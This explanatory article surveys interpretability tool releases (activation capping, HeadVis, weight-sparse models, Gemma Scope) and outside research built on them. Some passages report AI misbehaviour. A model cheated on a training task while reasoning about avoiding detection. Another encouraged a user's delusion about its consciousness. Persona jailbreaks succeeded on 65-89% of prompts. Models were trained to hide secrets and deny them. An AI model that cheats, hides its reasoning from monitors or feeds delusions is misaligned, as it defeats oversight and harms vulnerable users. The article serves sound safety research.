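Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they stayed near the assistant end, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Their position depended mainly on the latest user message. Distance from the assistant end predicted harmful answers only moderately (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52), partly because it doesn't show which character the model has adopted. For example, angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant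 end, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use "activation capping", which despite its name sets a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 3, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3, 5) and one of (4, 5) stays the same, whereas ordinary steering would shift both.

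Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each model, gave the best results. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded, which they say is about average for ordinary assistant answers. The cap must therefore change many activations in harmless conversations, so it could make the model worse at normal work.

They found no such loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so about a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The researchers chose the layers and τ based on results from these same tests, which probably makes the figures somewhat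 too favourable.

The researchers also replayed whole conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. Language models played most of the users in this research, and none of the three models studied used a mixture-of-experts design or reasoned at length before answering, so the results may not apply to current commercial systems.

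The Neuronpedia demo shows the default Llama 3.3 70B beside the capped version. Visitors can use prepared conversations or write their own, see how far the model drifts along the axis, and share the result. Chanin and colleagues invited people to try to break the capped model and said it was "not unbreakable of course".

### HeadVis

An attention head, which copies information between tokens, is harder to display than an SAE latent. A latent has one value per token, but a head has a weight for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token, which comes to 131,328 weights for a 512-token passage.

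HeadVis summarises these weights over a large collection of text. For each head, it shows the passages with the strongest attention. Pointing at a token displays lines connecting it to the tokens it attends to and the later tokens that attend to it. The page also lists the tokens that most often send or receive attention. A search tool ranks a model's heads by a few scores, such as how much they attend to the previous token or how widely they spread their attention. This tool is much needed for a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which has 5,120 heads.

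Lin and Chanin use it to find an induction head, which helps a model repeat sequences, among the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Their example text repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". At each token of the repeated name, the head attends to the token that followed it last time, which is the token the model should predict next. The induction score is a head's average attention weight on that position, so induction heads rank highest.

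The induction score counts only exact repetitions, so a search by that score can miss heads that match words in other ways. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhyming words. On the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream", which suggests that a line break comes next. Other heads match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle".

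Some attention heads have several functions. Anthropic had earlier identified a head in Haiku that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, the same head also joined the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three functions, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the functions are distinct. Browsing the displays gave an incomplete description, however. When they tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, and nothing in the displays had suggested a limit.

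Another head was much harder to interpret. Its strongest examples were full of places and people but followed no obvious rule. The researchers guessed that it picks out whatever doesn't belong, and tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit the rule.

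In one of those, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so the tokens alone could not explain the attention. Luger and colleagues found this with internal tools that rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens and break an attention weight down into SAE-like features. The open release leaves out that ranking. It also leaves out the option to enter new text, which they had used to test the city sentences.

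Anthropic's *headvis* repository is a reference implementation that the company doesn't maintain. It contains the browser interface and a specification for the data, but users must write the programs that produce the data for their own models. Decode did this for 37 models, using text from the Pile. Anthropic separately hosts saved results for some of Haiku's attention heads.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

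In an ordinary model, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and give each neuron many functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* limits the connections, which prevents much of this because spreading a concept widely would use up connections the model needs elsewhere. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It gradually tightens the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

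To test whether this helps, OpenAI wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, it pruned the model to find the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the job with everything else fixed at its average value. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

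The circuit that closes quotation marks, described earlier, has only nine connections. A circuit for closing lists is more revealing because researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model must close a list with one bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

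Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so a leading sparse model would be impractical to build. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing models instead, but its experiments with this are preliminary.

A weakness of the pruning method is that it can evidently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. But pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she".

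In another test, the right answer was "him" or "her", matching the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, then tried the resulting circuits on sentences with two men or two women. Many of the circuits failed almost completely, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes this to the pruning rather than to sparse training. He set removed components to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average, and he thinks this may have made the circuits less faithful.

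In Neuronpedia's visualizer, a visitor selects an MLP neuron and sees which numbers in the residual stream it reads and writes, and which other neurons use the same numbers, with labels from the prompt Decode wrote for Python. The visualizer doesn't use pruning, and it covers only MLPs. The bracket and variable-type circuits that OpenAI studied in the model it posted on Hugging Face both depend on attention heads, so the visualizer can't show either in full. Lin and colleagues warned that the work had "not yet been fully validated", and Neuronpedia still lists it as a beta release.

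### Weightpedia

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's project on single weights has its own site, Weightpedia, which is independent of Decode and OpenAI. They judge success by whether a short Python function correctly predicts when a weight matters.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the search. For each weight, their program finds the text where removing it matters most and gives this to Gemini 3 Flash, which proposes up to 100 functions. To test a function, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the function returns "true", and measures how much of the lost performance comes back. It then does the reverse and restores the weight only where the function returns "false". The score is

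min(recovery where true, 1 − recovery where false)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true cuts the increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0008, that recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that is true for more than half of all tokens doesn't count, because it could succeed by being broad. One weight in OpenAI's model passed with a function that checks for the Python keywords "import" and "from".

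The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed, first on the text used to write the functions and then reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, mixed text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because they have the same design and training text. OpenAI's model may score highest partly because code is more regular than prose. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31%, than the strict test does. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

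Most of the functions check a single token or its neighbours, so they can't describe a weight that matters, for example, only inside an open string. The true share of explainable weights could therefore be higher. But the standard is lenient in one way, because a function only has to describe when a weight matters, not what it does. For a number-detecting neuron in OpenAI's model, the functions separated the weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers but didn't explain how the neuron combines them.

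### What each release required of Decode

The Assistant Axis for the 16 capped layers of Llama 3.3 70B consists of only about 131,000 numbers, plus a minimum for each layer. The demo is expensive to run, however, because Decode has to keep a 70-billion-parameter model available and generate two replies to every new message, one with capping and one without.

OpenAI's model is small and takes little compute to run, but it didn't fit Neuronpedia's existing pages. Decode had to design a new visualizer for this one model, as well as the special labels and dataset described earlier.

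Most of the computing for HeadVis happens in advance. Once Decode has processed a model's attention heads, visitors can browse the saved results without a GPU, and researchers can download the same files. Adding a model mainly requires running the program again, which helps explain how HeadVis could launch with 37 models while the other two demos have one each.

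## Why labs release this way, and what they keep back

The labs explain in their announcements why they publish interpretability tools, but they say much less about why they publish them with nonprofits. Outsiders have to infer those reasons from how the releases work.

### What the labs say

In 2024, Google DeepMind said it released its tools openly mainly because SAEs were expensive to train, which limited what researchers outside industry could attempt. It added that some of the largest earlier projects had used proprietary models, so other researchers couldn't easily build on that work.

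The cost argument is convincing for a suite of hundreds of SAEs, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's Jacobian lens. According to the README for the lens code, about 100 texts are enough to fit a usable lens, so researchers who have a model's weights can do this themselves.

Anthropic gave other reasons for releasing its circuit tracer. It cited a recent piece by its CEO, Dario Amodei, on the urgency of interpretability, and said that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities. It hoped that outsiders would use the tools to study models and would also improve them. Anthropic released NLAs to support further development and give other researchers hands-on experience.

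Google DeepMind also had a product in mind. It hoped Gemma Scope would make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". On the same day, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced Gemma Scope to developers as one of three additions to the Gemma 2 family, along with a new 2B model and a set of content filters. The four authors, one of whom was a product manager, told developers that the additions would help them create "safer customer experiences".

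The safety reasons can still be sincere, since a model that outsiders study closely is useful for both purposes. Google also seems to have got what it wanted. Of the 40 models Neuronpedia lists, 18 are Gemma models, 12 are from Alibaba's Qwen family and three are Llama models. The count somewhat overstates Gemma's lead, because ten of the 18 are the base and chat versions of the five Gemma 3 sizes.

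### What others can infer

One likely reason, at least for Anthropic, is that it can share a method while keeping its model private. It may have had little choice with NLAs, because the verbalizer for a Claude model is a retrained copy of that model, and publishing it would come close to publishing Claude's weights. A Jacobian lens for Claude would reveal far less, but nobody outside Anthropic could use it without access to Claude's activations.

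This doesn't explain why Google DeepMind did the same with tools for Google's own models. It also doesn't explain why either company works with Decode Research, since both could post their files and code themselves.

The work Decode saves the labs better explains the partnership. When Neuronpedia's code became open source in 2025, Lin still expected Decode to do most of the work in its collaborations in the near term. For the circuit tracer, Decode wrote a formal specification of the graph files, based on Anthropic's format. According to Lin, it also built a checker that lists errors in a file, so that other groups could upload graphs made with their own code.

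Decode also deals with complaints. When NLAs came out in May 2026, a Hacker News user reported that Neuronpedia's Llama example made no sense. Lin replied that any bad examples were Neuronpedia's fault, not Anthropic's. Decode had received two versions of the Llama NLA, and Lin thought the example came from the first, which was less coherent.

The labs still do some interface work. Anthropic, for example, designed the original graph display and wrote the HeadVis viewer. The labs mostly avoid the continuing work of running models for the public, processing data for new models and answering questions, though Anthropic bears some of the cost as one of the site's funders. The labs don't mention this saving in their announcements, and it may not be why they chose the arrangement.

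Neuronpedia also has an audience that a new site would lack. Lindsey and colleagues reported that users had made over 7,000 attribution graphs there by early August 2025. Users made almost 5,000 of these in the first two weeks, or about 330 a day, and roughly 40 a day afterwards, so much of the early use was probably out of curiosity. Some researchers may also have switched to running the code on their own machines, which these figures don't count.

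Another reason is that the people involved already know each other. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested Decode's computing grant, reviewed Anthropic's Jacobian lens paper, supplied some of the data for the first version of Neuronpedia, and co-wrote the five-organisation post on circuit tracing. David Chanin applied for funding to work on Decode's software at the request of a donor on Manifund, who then paid the full amount.

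The field is so small that these relationships could largely explain why the labs keep choosing the same partner. It is less clear that the labs release tools to recruit. People who learn interpretability on Gemma or with Anthropic's methods may later be good candidates for jobs at those labs, but the announcements don't mention hiring.

### Why Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope

The Google DeepMind team had cut back its basic research on SAEs by the time Gemma Scope 2 came out. Google DeepMind said so in the summary at the top of its post for other researchers, but left it out of the announcement on the company's main blog. In that announcement, it wrote that the tools could help "trace potential risks across the entire 'brain' of the model" and that, to its knowledge, the release was the largest of its kind by an AI lab.

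The two decisions are compatible because the team had stopped trying to invent better SAEs, but existing ones could still be useful to others. Google DeepMind said the first Gemma Scope had made possible work on hallucinations, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used the first set in its teaching material and was due to switch to the new one. Without a second release, these users would have had to stay with an older model or pay for their own SAEs.

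The original argument about cost also still applied. Google DeepMind already had the experience and software from the first release, so it could produce a second far more easily than an academic group. The team may therefore have wanted to serve existing users, and it may also have wanted to promote Gemma 3. The posts don't show which motive mattered more, or why the team made the second release so much larger when it was moving away from the method.

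### What is open

The licences are mostly permissive. The SAE weights in the first Gemma Scope have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. However, the Gemma 2 models have a separate Google licence. An SAE is of little use without its model, so most users have to accept both licences.

Neuronpedia's code has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use if the copyright notice stays in place. Decode offers its data on the same terms. A company could therefore run a private copy of the site on its own closed models without publishing the results. By April 2026, the code had 98 public copies on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects.

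Anthropic released the Jacobian lens code under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with the test prompts it wrote for the paper. The download contains no language models, and users have to follow the licence of whichever model they choose.

### What stays closed

Anthropic withholds Claude's weights, the transcoders and NLAs it trained on Claude, and some internal tools, including those it left out of HeadVis. It does publish saved results, such as graphs and attention heads from its Haiku models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also comes with interactive pages of Jacobian lens output for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers can explore these pages in detail, but only for prompts Anthropic chose, so they can't look for cases where the method fails.

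This matters most for safety claims. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and Anthropic reports that the NLA explanations showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. These explanations often contain false details, so an independent check would be valuable, but nobody outside Anthropic can run one.

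Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope SAEs on text like that used to train the original Gemma models. Google has not published that text, so outsiders can use and test the SAEs but can't repeat the training exactly.

### Do releases for other models count?

Some critics think such releases don't open the models that matter. In the Hacker News discussion of NLAs, the commenter rvz argued that the release "does not count", because Anthropic would apply the work to Claude but never publish Claude's weights, even for research. Another accused the company of living off open-source work without contributing anything meaningful. A third replied that the NLAs, whichever model they explain, are themselves open models that people can download and use.

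A stronger reply is that the methods transfer to open models. Several groups reproduced many of Anthropic's circuit-tracing findings on small open models. Nanda's commentary, published in Dehaene and colleagues, partially replicates the Jacobian lens results on a Qwen model. According to Lin, the NLAs for open models show planning in poetry, as Claude's did.

But some of Anthropic's results don't carry over to the open models. One Hacker News commenter tried to reproduce a case in which Claude's NLA had inferred that a user was Russian, but the open model's NLA took the sentence for a post from American Reddit. Lin explained that many of Anthropic's examples reveal what Claude was trained on, so there was no reason to expect them in Llama or Gemma.

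A replication on an open model shows that a method can work and makes Anthropic's results on Claude more believable in general. It can't confirm a particular finding about Claude, such as Mythos Preview's internal reasoning when it cheated. Even Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to review its paper, ran the replication on Qwen. The critics are right about this limit. Google DeepMind made much the same complaint in 2024 about SAEs for proprietary models, and it applies equally to Google's own closed Gemini models.

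Still, rvz goes too far in saying the release doesn't count. Outsiders found many of NLAs' weaknesses by testing the released pairs, and those weaknesses are a good reason to read Anthropic's claims about Claude more cautiously.

### Who looks after the code

HeadVis and the Jacobian lens code are both reference implementations that Anthropic doesn't maintain or accept contributions to. Anthropic asks people to report security problems in HeadVis but doesn't promise to fix them. In the HeadVis README, it suggests using Claude Code, its coding agent, to write the data programs missing from the release, and directs users who need an SAE to Decode's library, SAELens.

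This fits poorly with the hope Anthropic expressed in 2025 that outsiders would improve its tools. They can still change their own copies, but the improvements won't reach people who download the original. Decode partly makes up for this, for instance with its improved Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia calls the J++ Lens. The lack of upkeep probably matters less for the lens than for a larger program, because the method takes only a few lines of mathematics.

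The NLA project is more open to outside contributions. Lin and Chanin encourage people to submit improvements to the public code and newly trained NLAs to Neuronpedia.

The circuit tracer has had the most lasting support. Its code is now on Decode's GitHub account, and co-author Michael Hanna was still updating it in April 2026, almost 11 months after the release, with help from an outside contributor. It has probably had more support than the lens or HeadVis because some of its authors kept working on it, while nobody at Anthropic did the same for the other two.

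Volunteer upkeep can also confuse users. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, where Python users would normally get the package, shows that it comes from another user's copy of the code, not from Decode's account. Anyone who installs it from there depends on that user to keep the copy up to date with the original.

### Other ways to release

Companies and universities have also published interpretability tools without a partner at launch. Most of these tools reached Neuronpedia anyway:

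| Release | Trained by | Model from | On Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Google | Demo at launch, more pages later |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Alibaba | One layer from each of three models |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Meta | Yes |
| SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | Meta | Added in November 2025 |
| SAE for GPT-2 Small | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| Weight-sparse transformer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Visualizer five months after the paper |

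Alibaba is the closest comparison to Google DeepMind because it also trained SAEs for its own open models. Alibaba Cloud describes 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen models, trained on half a billion tokens from the models' pretraining data. Google DeepMind used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope, or 8 to 32 times as many. Like Google, Alibaba could use training text that outsiders don't have.

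Alibaba is more direct about the practical benefits. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents the SAEs as tools for developing models as well as understanding them. For example, developers can compare which latents different benchmarks activate and drop benchmarks that test much the same thing. The paper also suggests using SAEs to find topics missing from training data. If these uses work, publishing the SAEs makes Qwen more attractive to developers, which is similar to what Google wanted for Gemma.

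Fudan University's OpenMOSS team and Goodfire trained SAEs on Meta's Llama models, so neither needed its own model. Goodfire had a commercial reason to do this, since the same SAEs power Ember, its interpretability service for developers, according to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* requires users to accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence because it works on a Meta model. Google owns Gemma, so it was free to choose a simpler licence for its SAEs.

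People could use certain latents to steer a model towards harmful output, so Goodfire removed such latents before publishing. It took out about 30% of the latents in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% in the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead latents, which never fire, so it is unclear how many Goodfire removed for safety. The missing latents are a drawback for anyone studying harmful behaviour, though Goodfire lets safety researchers apply for access to the ones it filters out of Ember.

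Anyone could already download Goodfire's SAE when Neuronpedia added it "by popular demand", so researchers evidently wanted the labels, search and a hosted 70-billion-parameter model as well as the weights.

When a lab only posts code, outsiders adapt and maintain it, as they did with OpenAI's early releases. Lin's GitHub account, *hijohnnylin*, still has an adapted copy of the OpenAI code for labelling neurons that Neuronpedia started from. It also has a copy of OpenAI's SAE code from which someone had removed the requirements for particular software versions. Old research code often stops working without this kind of routine maintenance.

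OpenAI did more of the work itself for its weight-sparse models. SourcePulse's *circuit_sparsity* describes several trained models with up to 475 million parameters and a dashboard for exploring the pruned circuits, which Decode's visualizer doesn't show. SourcePulse found no licence in the README, and the lack of one could deter companies from using the code.

Working with Decode from the start mainly affects how soon a tool appears on Neuronpedia and how much of it the site covers. It has little effect on who can download the weights, which depends on the developer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes its SAEs for Qwen3 as a comprehensive public release and calls such collections shared research infrastructure. But when the paper appeared in June, it promised the code and weights only "in the coming months".

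## What outside researchers found with the tools

When Google DeepMind launched Gemma Scope 2, it said the first release had enabled research on hallucinations, on secrets hidden in a model, and on training safer models. The studies of hallucinations and secrets show in detail what the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contributed. More recent work uses Gemma Scope 2 and the circuit-tracer library to examine fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning.

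### Names a model doesn't recognise

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. This often happens when a user asks about a person or thing the model has no information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked inside Gemma 2 2B and 9B for a signal that separates names the model has information about from names it doesn't.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then ran Gemma Scope SAEs on the last token of each name and scored every latent:

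score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

A latent that fires on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a latent that works for all four types of name, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the types and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. They found a latent for known names the same way, but subtracted the rate for unknown names from the rate for known ones.

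The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The top "unknown" latent fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". It also fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if it tracks what the model learned in training.

Next, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers studied with Fudan University's SAEs.

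The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, and adding one that large might cause refusals even if the model normally decides in some other way. A second experiment is better evidence because it only removes something. When the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

The researchers also found a likely mechanism. Some attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the question, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Steering the model with the "unknown" latent made these heads attend less to known names too.

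The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. Anthropic found "can't answer" latents in Claude that familiar names suppress, which suggests that other models work similarly.

Searching both models required 68 residual-stream SAEs, one per layer, and the team would have struggled to train that many. It could have trained a probe to separate known from unknown names without any SAE, but a probe learns whatever distinction its training examples contain. Nobody had trained these latents to recognise unfamiliar names, which makes it more striking that one of them does so for players, films, cities and songs.

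In the study's last experiment, the researchers looked for latents that predict wrong answers in the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. They used an SAE published by Joseph Bloom because Gemma Scope had none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent had an AUROC of 73.2, which means there was a 73.2% chance that it gave a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. Guessing would score 50. The researchers found similar latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

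### Secret words and hidden instructions

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. They made 20 versions, each with its own secret word. A version's secret word never appeared in its training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. It also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

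To find the word with an SAE, the researchers averaged each latent's value over a reply, then matched each of the strongest latents to a token. They compared this method with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, and with methods that use only the model's text. The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts.

| Method | Success in ten attempts |
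|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 17.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

With 20 versions, the gap between 75% and 55% is only four words. Five guesses in each of ten attempts also gives a person up to 50 candidates to check. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, but an auditor who didn't know the word could not have chosen the layer that way.

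The other model did so well because the game requires good hints, which a model with a hidden goal would have no reason to give. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) therefore added two other kinds of secret. In one, Gemma 2 9B answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but never reveals the instruction.

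A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. In the SAE condition, it received the latents that ranked highest by this score:

score = average activation × log(1 / density)

The formula favours latents with a low density, meaning they rarely fire. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average activation of 5 and a density of 10% scores 11.5. One with an average activation of 3 and a density of 0.01% scores 27.6, so the auditor sees it first.

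In ordinary conversations, information from the SAE or the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The tools were picking up the secret itself, since applying them to the model before its secret training didn't help, apart from a small effect in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some instructions.

When the auditor questioned the model directly, text-based methods worked better than SAEs and the logit lens, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret. Writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or having the model write the user's side of the conversation led to the right answer more than 90% of the time in the gender and Base64 settings. Lists of tokens also helped the auditor more than written descriptions of latents, whose usefulness depended on their quality.

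An earlier draft of this study made the internal methods look better than they were. Its training data for the Taboo and gender models was almost entirely about the secret, which biased the activations towards it. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. Neel Nanda, a co-author, raised the same concern about planted motives in his review of the Jacobian lens.

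The team chose models that already had public SAEs, so the releases influenced which models it studied. But each setting needed an SAE for only one layer, which a funded group could have trained. The logit lens and the text-based methods needed no release beyond the model's weights.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind names training safer models as a third use but gives no method or result for it. A developer might be able to use an SAE to find latents for an unwanted concept, then ablate them during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to rely on that concept.

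### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the independent researcher Chopra used Gemma Scope 2 to study what this does to the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model: one on logical inference, one on school mathematics, one on refusing harmful requests and one on calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 examples each, and the last used 50.

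Chopra compared activations from before and after fine-tuning by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. After fine-tuning on logical inference, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 (0.509 in the paper's introduction) for the SAE's latent values. The difference was smaller in earlier layers. Chopra concludes that the activations' meaning changed greatly even though the activations themselves stayed stable.

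Part of the gap may come from how SAEs work. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1.1, 0.9) to (10, 0.9, 1.1). The large first number dominates, so the cosine similarity is above 0.999. Suppose also that the SAE handles the first number with a constant and has one latent for each of the others, with a threshold of 1. The latent values then change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), and their similarity is zero even though the activation has barely moved. Gemma 3's activations also have a dominant direction, and JumpReLU latents also switch on and off at a threshold. Chopra doesn't describe a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the drop this effect causes.

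Chopra then found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, shifted the original activations along each one, and counted the latents that switched on or off. For the directions that flipped an unusual number of latents, a program looked up labels on Neuronpedia, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety.

The most surprising claim is that training on refusals mainly affects early layers. Chopra counts 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task had more at layer 7. But the method always takes the top ten latents for each unusual direction, so the claim depends on finding three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

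The claim that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated abilities is also based on a very small sample. At layer 22, four of the ten flipped latents for logical inference concerned code. Each classification depends on an automatic label, and such labels are often wrong.

A more reliable result is that the change at layer 7 was concentrated in very few directions. A single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of it, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. This result comes directly from the raw activations, without an SAE.

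Chopra used nine SAEs, covering three layers and three widths, each with ready-made labels for thousands of latents. One person could hardly have produced these alone, so this study depended on the release more than any other discussed here. Its weaknesses come from the analysis, not the released files.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines what changes when developers train a model to reason at length before answering. Its adapters are transcoders whose latents represent the difference between the original model and the reasoning version. The paper uses the circuit-tracer code to draw attribution graphs of that difference.

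In one graph, the model writes "Wait" while working on a problem about number bases, as reasoning models often do before they reconsider a step. The largest contributions came from adapter latents that directly promote words like "Wait". The graph showed no sign that the model was checking its work or expressing uncertainty. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

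This suggests that the word may be partly a habit from training and not the result of noticing a mistake. But this kind of graph leaves out much of what attention does, so it could omit an error check that works through attention. Without the library, the researchers would have had to write similar tracing code from scratch.

### Checking steps of reasoning

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested whether an attribution graph reveals that a model has made a mistake. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out solutions to arithmetic problems, logical expressions and school word problems. A program marked each step of the arithmetic and logic solutions right or wrong. A larger Llama model marked each step of the word problems, and people checked many of its decisions.

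The team, mostly at Meta, replaced the model's MLPs with its own transcoders and used circuit-tracer to compute a graph for each step. It then reduced each graph to statistics such as how many latents were active, how strongly they fired and how densely they were connected. The team trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong. The table compares this classifier with the best alternative on each task. The last column shows how many correct steps it would wrongly flag if set to catch 95% of the errors.

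| Task | AUROC from graphs | Best alternative | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |

The arithmetic result is strong, but the others are far from practical. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. Catching 19 of those 20 would mean also flagging about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to use as an everyday checker and present it as a way to study errors.

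The best alternatives in the table use only the model's output scores and need no training on labelled steps. Two probes that were trained on labelled steps are a fairer comparison, but they scored only 53 to 56. Those scores are surprisingly low, since Google DeepMind found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did. The probes used an average over all the tokens in a step, so a different design might have done better.

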